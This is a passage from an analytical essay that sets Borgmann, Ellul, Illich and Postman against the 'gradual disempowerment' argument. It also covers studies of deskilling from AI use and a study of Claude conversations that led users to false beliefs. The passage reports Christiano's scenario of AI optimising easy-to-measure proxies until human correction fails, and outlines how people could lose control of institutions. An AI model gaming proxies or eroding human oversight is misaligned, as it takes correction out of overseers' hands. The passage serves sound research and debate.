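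A difficult video game is a test case for the requirement of engagement. In December 2023 Willis Gibson, a 13-year-old from Oklahoma, became the first person known to play the original Nintendo version of *Tetris* until it crashed, after about 38 minutes. He had practised for about two years and learned from other players. Borgmann told Wood that Nintendo games had a low threshold and low rewards, but that description fits Gibson's achievement poorly. The claim that players end up feeling worse is also doubtful. In 2022 Matti Vuorre and colleagues, who had followed nearly 39,000 players of seven games for six weeks, reported that time spent playing had little or no effect on well-being.

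Borgmann made a better objection with the example of a perfect running simulator. A jogger considers a job that would take her away from her mountain paths, and the employer offers her a machine that reproduces them, down to the smell of the pines. He argued that running on the machine would differ from running in the mountains even if it felt the same. She could leave the simulation whenever she liked or swap the mountains for a rainforest, but to run on a real mountain, she has to drive there and put up with the weather. He called simulated experiences "disposable" and "discontinuous" for this reason.

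The objection holds for a simulator that gives its user whatever she wants. It doesn't hold for *Tetris*, which drops pieces in an order the player can't choose and ends the game when he makes too many mistakes. The player can quit whenever he likes, but so can a runner. Borgmann advised parents to become devoted "runners or chess players or musicians", although chess doesn't expose players to the weather and demands little of the body. If chess can be a focal practice, so can some video games. Most video games probably don't qualify, because their designers adjust them to keep people playing.

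The third case is a meal that someone cooks by hand although a machine would cook it better. If the cook only wants good food, she should use the machine. Verbeek points out that people do not keep up the culture of the table to relieve hunger, so a more efficient way of doing that is no substitute for it. But the cook's choice also affects her guests. They may enjoy slightly tough lamb from a friend who has spent the afternoon on it, but a child with a dangerous nut allergy should have the machine's dinner if the machine is better at keeping nuts out. The value of a practice can outweigh small losses in quality when everyone at the table shares in it, but not a risk to someone who gets little from it.

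### Whether choosing is enough

The family around Borgmann's stove had to work to stay warm, but a family that chops wood despite having a working boiler could stop without losing anything they need. Their work may then seem like play-acting, in which they pretend that something depends on them.

Chess suggests that a practice can survive automation. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and today a phone can beat any human player. Yet Chess.com, the largest site for the game, passed 100 million registered members in 2022. Players don't seem to mind that a machine could find better moves, because they want to find the moves themselves. Nobody ever needed chess or marathons, so automation could not make them unnecessary.

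Cooking and carpentry are different because people used to depend on them. A grandfather who made the family's furniture knew his work mattered. If he now makes a chair for a house full of good chairs, he is just as skilled but no longer needed in the same way. Borgmann's advice about resolve can keep him working, but it can't make him needed again. He may be partly needed again if his granddaughter wants a chair made by him, since no factory can supply one.

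### Games and chosen purposes

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher asks what people would do if machines took over nearly all useful work. He welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work makes most people's lives worse. But he worries that automation will break the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines make the scientific discoveries, for example, people can enjoy the results but can't take credit for them.

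Danaher considers whether people should merge with machines to stay useful, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, a life of activities whose stakes are low or artificial, above all games. Such a life needn't involve computers. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use clubs. Danaher argues that games still offer mastery and achievement when nothing practical depends on the result.

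By this definition, much of what Borgmann valued is a game, because a hiker could take a helicopter and a fly-fisher could buy trout. Danaher is content with obstacles that people invent, while Borgmann wanted obstacles that people had not made and could not alter to suit themselves, such as a river. The weakness of invented obstacles is that players can change the rules when they get bored. But chess players have kept the same rules for centuries, so a shared tradition can be almost as hard for a player to change as a river.

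Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do anything physically possible. People would then lose their jobs, and many leisure activities would lose their point. If a drug gives the same health and strength as exercise, nobody needs to go to the gym. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He replies that people could still have pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake or adopt artificial purposes that require their own effort. Traditions and other people's wishes could also give them tasks that only they can perform.

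Borgmann would have accepted most of these replies but not pleasure on its own, since he held that a run is worth more than the same feelings in a simulator. Bostrom is more willing to count pleasure as a good even if the person does nothing to earn it. They disagree about value, and predicting what machines will do cannot settle that disagreement.

The solved world also poses a problem for Borgmann's reform. He wanted technology to remove accidental limits and leave the genuine ones, but a drug that could give anyone any amount of endurance would leave only the limits people chose to keep. Runners would have to ban the drug, much as they now ban thick soles. Focal practices would then depend on rules to keep them difficult, which would make them more like Danaher's games.

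### Whose idea of a good life

Borgmann recommends hiking, fly-fishing and playing the violin, as one might expect of a philosophy professor in Montana. Achterhuis, who runs and hikes himself, agrees with another critic, Gordon Brittan, that Borgmann can make only a "hortatory" case for such activities. He thinks deictic discourse can encourage people who already like these things but gives others no reason to choose them. He also cites a lecture, "Stop running", in which Pieter Tijmes argued that running is solitary and so a poor basis for solidarity.

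Tijmes's point applies only to some runners. Parkrun, a free five-kilometre run that volunteers organize every Saturday morning, began with 13 runners in a London park in 2004 and has spread to more than 20 countries. It has the regularity and company that Borgmann thought a practice needed. Achterhuis also observes that runners use many modern devices, but this fits Borgmann's plan to keep devices in a supporting role.

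The charge of paternalism is more serious. By Achterhuis's account, Borgmann claimed that people in technologically advanced countries were no happier than others, then appeared to concede when Brittan cited surveys that showed the opposite. He still went on criticizing television. Achterhuis concludes that Borgmann was tacitly relying on a distinction between true and false needs, which would let a philosopher tell contented people that they are not really happy.

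That conclusion is stronger than Borgmann needed. He could have granted that these people were happy and relied on the idea of a given human end, but he should then have defended that idea openly instead of appealing to surveys. He did say that nobody should impose a particular practice on others, and he defended a wide variety of practices. He also argued that governments are never neutral, because the roads and public places they build already favour some ways of living.

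Testimony is enough reason to invite a neighbour for a run, but a weaker reason to tax her for someone else's violin lessons. Voters do pay for parks and libraries without proof that these are good for people, but the neighbour can fairly ask that her own preferences count too, including a preference for a quiet evening watching television.

Borgmann answers the charge that focal practices reflect class taste by pointing out that people of every class and culture have shared meals. But the conditions that make shared meals possible are not equally available to every class. Surveys of American shop and restaurant workers in the late 2010s found that about two-thirds knew their shifts less than two weeks ahead, which makes a fixed family dinner hard to arrange. Oregon now requires large employers in retail, hospitality and food service to give two weeks' notice. A law like this makes family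 dinners easier to plan without requiring anyone to have them, and it is easier to justify to people who don't share Borgmann's tastes than a subsidy for hand-made chairs.

### Skill when AI does the work

Recent studies have tested whether people lose skill or interest when AI takes over part of a task. The best known concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight suspicious spots. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

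The drop would matter a great deal to patients if the doctors had lost skill, but the study's design can't establish that. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so the patients or the workload may have changed. Something besides the doctors' skill does seem to have changed, because the detection rate was low even with the software. Examinations that used it in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it, although randomized trials have generally found that such software helps find them.

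A randomized trial gives firmer evidence about beginners. In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported on 52 programmers, mostly junior, using a Python library they did not know. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, those with AI averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

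How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas scored about as well as people without it, while those who let it write the code did badly. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the better scorers may have been more curious. The trial was also small and measured what people knew on the same day, not what they could do a month later.

These results suggest that when devices remove demands, as Borgmann claims they do, the skills those demands taught suffer. They can't show that a good life needs demanding activity. If the software always worked and found more adenomas than any doctor, a hospital might sensibly accept some loss of skill, and a doctor who disliked staring at a screen could spend the time talking to her patients. A programmer, meanwhile, might keep all her skill and still be bored by checking a machine's code.

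Boredom is closer to what Borgmann cared about. In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues published four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did short office tasks, such as writing an e-mail or suggesting ideas. After using AI for one task, people who did a different task alone reported less interest and more boredom than before. The AI had improved their work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second.

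This looks like a rising threshold, since ordinary effort became less attractive after a period of help. However, the participants did tasks that researchers had set, and they reported their feelings within minutes. Borgmann expected effort to be unpleasant at first and the reward to come later, to people who had chosen an activity they loved. To test that, researchers would have to follow new runners or guitarists long enough to see who keeps going, and ask whether AI in the rest of their lives made it easier or harder to continue.

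## Gradual human disempowerment compared with the older critiques

A programmer who lets AI write her code may lose skill and interest, but her employer still needs her to check the result. If AI takes over the checking too, she loses her bargaining power along with her job. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) concluded that if this happened across a whole society, people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Another version appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

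### Why institutions serve people

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
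4. Organizations that insist on keeping people will lose out to those that replace them.
5. As people drop out, they lose their means of influence, and institutions lose their reasons to look after them.
6. Losses in the economy, culture and politics make one another worse.

In the end, people might be unable to secure even what they need to live, with no way of regaining control.

In the argument about gradual disempowerment, the influence that people have without trying matters most. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and it has to avoid giving orders that its soldiers would refuse. If it taxed AI companies instead and machines did the fighting, it would lose both incentives. People would also lose their influence as consumers if they had no income to spend. They now shape culture by choosing which songs and ideas to pass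 on, but ideas that AI systems pass to one another could spread without any person liking them.

These losses can reinforce one another. A company that grows rich from automation can pay for lobbyists to oppose limits on automation and for publicity that makes those limits look foolish. Weaker limits then make the company richer.

Within AI safety, Paul Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019) anticipated this argument with a scenario he called "going out with a whimper". He expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A police chief, for instance, can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. At first, people would notice such failures and correct them. Eventually the corrections would become too complicated for human reasoning, and AI would have to find them by trial and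 error, again guided by something easy to measure. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while.

This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole society. Christiano presented it as a danger if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if each company's AI does exactly what the company wants, people can still lose influence because the company no longer needs people.

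### Familiar mechanisms

The January 2025 paper cites none of the four critics. Its closest references are to the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and to an article on technological determinism by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Dafoe argued that economic and military competition pushes societies towards technologies that make them powerful, so the authors may have encountered something like Ellul's premise about rivalry indirectly.

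Of the older critics, Ellul has the most in common with the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. His premises about rivalry, interlocking methods and politicians' reliance on technicians all have counterparts there. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, applied the last premise to AI in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He predicted that politicians would gradually become "passthroughs" for AI advisers. He expects the advice to make politicians better at representing voters, who may well approve at first.

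In Ellul's account, values change because people come to admire efficiency. Duvenaud expects machines to exchange more and more of culture among themselves and competition to favour whatever grows fastest, which would allow a culture to change even if people's own views stayed the same.

The institutions that Illich blamed for making people dependent still needed clients. A school system needs pupils to justify its budget, and a hospital needs patients. In the 2025 argument, people are in a worse position because they depend on institutions that do not need them even as clients.

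Borgmann helps to explain why people might go along with gradual disempowerment, since few people rebel when their lives are comfortable. Duvenaud thinks the early stages will be pleasant, perhaps for a long time, with cheaper goods and better services.

Borgmann's contrast between a lord who depends on servants and the owner of a boiler also fits politics, though he did not use it that way. A government with automated police and automated factories to tax would no longer depend on its citizens for policing or revenue, just as the boiler owner does not depend on servants for heat.

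### Whether employers' need for workers protected them

In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues disagree with the older critics about the past. They think that institutions have served human interests fairly well because they needed people. Ellul thought people were losing sight of their own purposes at a time when factories and armies needed them badly. In his account, the need itself did harm, because an organization that depends on people has to make them fit its requirements.

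A blog post that builds on the 2025 paper, *human empowerment in an ai society*, takes a position between the two. It treats disempowerment as already happening whenever people lose influence over systems they take part in.

The Ford Motor Company's early assembly line gives some support to both sides. In 1913, as the company introduced the line, so many men quit that it had to hire about 52,000 people in a year to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. Ford needed the workers, so in January 1914 it roughly doubled pay to five dollars a day, and turnover fell sharply. But it didn't slow the line or make the work more varied.

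The table sets out what each view implies about industrial labour. The critics did not make these forecasts themselves.

| View | What the need for workers did | What happens if employers stop needing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul | Made firms reshape workers to fit the process | Pressure to reshape them eases |
| Illich | Made people dependent on what wages can buy | They stay dependent but lose the wages |
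| Borgmann | Gave them goods in return for less engaging work | They live by consumption alone, if someone supplies the goods |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gave them power to win better pay and rights | They lose that power |

A contract General Motors signed with the car workers' union in 1950 fits Ellul's critique well. It tied pay to the cost of living and to rising productivity, and left most decisions about production to managers. It also recorded both sides' agreement that producing more with the same effort was a sound aim. The workers had the power to demand a great deal and used it mainly to get a share of the output. Kulveit and colleagues could count this as a success, since the workers got what they wanted, but Ellul would have asked how they came to want it, which wage figures can't settle.

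The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Factory owners needed workers throughout, but for twenty-five years of the earlier period the law banned unions, and a fast-growing population made each worker easy to replace. Allen puts more weight on how long it took for enough capital to accumulate. Under either explanation, employers' need for labour was not enough to make wages keep pace with output in the earlier period.

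Duvenaud's remark that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" is true only if the people who are needed can stop work or leave. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on slave labor, but being needed did not protect enslaved people because the planters held them by force.

Illich adds a point missing from the gradual disempowerment argument. A family that can feed itself for three months can stay on strike that long. If industrial society took away people's ability to feed themselves, as Illich claimed, it weakened their bargaining position long before machines could replace them entirely.

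The British handloom weavers came closest to the situation described in the 2025 paper. As power looms took their work, their number fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to only a few thousand by the 1860s. During that decline they repeatedly asked Parliament to regulate their wages, and Parliament refused. Many of their children found other jobs, but workers displaced by AI would not have that option if AI could do the other jobs too.

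However, people can keep some influence after they stop being economically useful. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments are wary of cutting their pensions, because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to grow old. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one even though oil could pay for much of the state. Kuwait also spends oil money on its citizens' health care and schooling, but its emir suspended parliament in 2024.

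Both states still need people to run them, so neither shows what full automation would do. They do suggest that the order of events matters, since people who secure rights while institutions need them may keep those rights for some time after that need ends.

### Owners, users and their AI

Wiblin raised the obvious objection that if people own all the AI systems, the profits will go to them and they will be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that people might keep a small share of an AI economy indefinitely, but thought they would be very vulnerable as owners of something they neither ran nor understood.

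The aristocracy is a doubtful example. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first factories. The Duke of Westminster's family is still among the richest because it owns a good deal of central London. People who own something scarce can do well out of an economy they don't run, as long as the law protects them. But most people don't own anything comparable, such as land in central London or a large stake in an AI company.

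Duvenaud's longer-term worry is that the machine economy will compete with people for land or energy. He imagines a family living comfortably on an acre while others come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of digital minds. He puts the chance of losing much of what people value by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, though he says that how people would lose their property is one of the fuzzier parts of the story. His estimate therefore rests on several untested steps.

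Another objection is that AI could strengthen ordinary people. Someone with a loyal AI adviser could understand a complicated planning law and find ten thousand others who object to it. Wiblin pointed out that unemployed citizens with such help would have more time and ability than ever to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that governments would restrict their freedom for that reason, because a state could not function if 30 or 40 per cent of the population could protest all day. He also expects governments to keep the most capable AI for themselves.

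His reply assumes that the government can already ignore its voters without consequence, which is what the argument is supposed to show. While elections still work, a good AI adviser could warn people which policies would weaken them later, but it could not restore bargaining power they had already lost. AI advisers would therefore help most if people used them early.

### Conflict and revolt

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes such scenarios as technological determinism, a charge also made against Ellul. He cites Winner in describing determinism. He objects that the 2025 paper includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. In his view, it treats people as onlookers, although workers have repeatedly organized against machines that threatened them. The Luddites destroyed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing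 machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. He also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ.

The riots had mixed results. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and textile machinery kept spreading. The farm labourers had more success, although courts hanged 19 of them and sentenced about 500 to transportation. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. These labourers were poor and badly organized, so their partial success is evidence that people with little bargaining power can sometimes stop a machine.

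Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in political life that happens before AI has transformed everything, because people expect it to. A forecast of disempowerment could prove false because it alarmed enough people to prevent it. The calls for a slower pace in 2026 are a modest example of people acting on such expectations.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept much of this, since they wrote their paper partly to encourage resistance. They could also reply that resistance often relies on a need for people that AI would remove. American screenwriters showed that people are not passive when they won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking for 148 days, but the strike worked because the studios could not replace them. Jedlička thinks skilled workers like these are better placed to organize than earlier workers were, which is true as long as employers need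 their skills.

He does not estimate how likely his alternatives are. He also concedes that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He has good grounds for saying other outcomes are possible, but he has not shown that gradual disempowerment is unlikely.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, have since helped look for signs of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed the AI their moral judgments or personal decisions.

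A small Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and no researcher read the users' messages. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

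| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076 per cent | 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048 per cent | 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018 per cent | 270 |

Severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer. Even so, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software, the most common use. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

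The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they probably missed people who regretted something later and never told Claude. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. Users also rated these cases higher than the average conversation. That fits Borgmann's view that people accept devices because they like what devices supply, although a good rating at the time does not show that the user would still approve a year later.

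The definitions leave out some of what the older critics cared about. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Illich would have counted that as a loss if she could no longer find her way without the device. The researchers also take a person's own values as the standard, so the study would not detect whether those values had slowly adapted to the technology, as Ellul feared.

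The study also does not measure influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection, because people working with AI will outcompete people working alone before AI replaces both. If the people working with AI leave decisions about values to it, institutions could drift away from what people want while people still hold the jobs. This is closer to Ellul than the main argument of the 2025 paper, because people would be losing control while the system still needed them.

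### Attempts to measure influence

Influence over institutions is harder to measure than what happens in a conversation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that someone must first decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also doesn't show how influence is distributed. A society in which one person in ten has full influence and the rest have none would average 0.1, as would a society in which everyone has a tenth of full influence. Formal authority is also a poor measure of influence, because officials may keep it after losing real control.

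Kulveit and colleagues proposed several indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of legislation. Duvenaud mentioned a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and social life. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a combined measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. That is a related but different question, since power could be evenly divided among AI companies while everyone else was losing it.

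Many of these indicators track how much AI does, which may not match how much influence people have lost. A mayor who takes AI advice on nine decisions in ten is still in charge if she can recognize bad advice and refuse it. A more informative measure would be how often officials change a decision after citizens object, and whether that happens less as AI takes over more of the work. Even this could mislead if officials reversed trivial decisions to improve the figure.

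### How much each critic anticipated

None of the four critics fully anticipated the argument, because none centered his case on institutions no longer needing people. Wiener came closer in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he warned that automation could leave an average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

Ellul anticipated why gradual disempowerment would be hard to stop, but he gave a different cause for people's dependence on the system. His theory even implies that some of the pressure on them should ease once machines do the work. His account best fits the period when people and AI work together.

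Illich anticipated that people who cannot provide for themselves would have little power to refuse, but he did not foresee institutions that could do without clients. His remedy was to protect what people can do unaided. This would still give them something to fall back on, provided they kept the land and energy it requires.

Borgmann anticipated that people would consent. His comparison of the lord's servants with the boiler illustrates the central mechanism of gradual disempowerment on a small scale, but he used it to show what the householder loses and did not discuss what happens to the servants.

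Of the older critics, Postman anticipated the least of the argument about gradual disempowerment. Some users told Claude that it knew better than they did, which fits his complaint that people defer to machines on questions of judgment. But he blamed people's beliefs, whereas a government that no longer needed its citizens could ignore them even if they trusted no machine.
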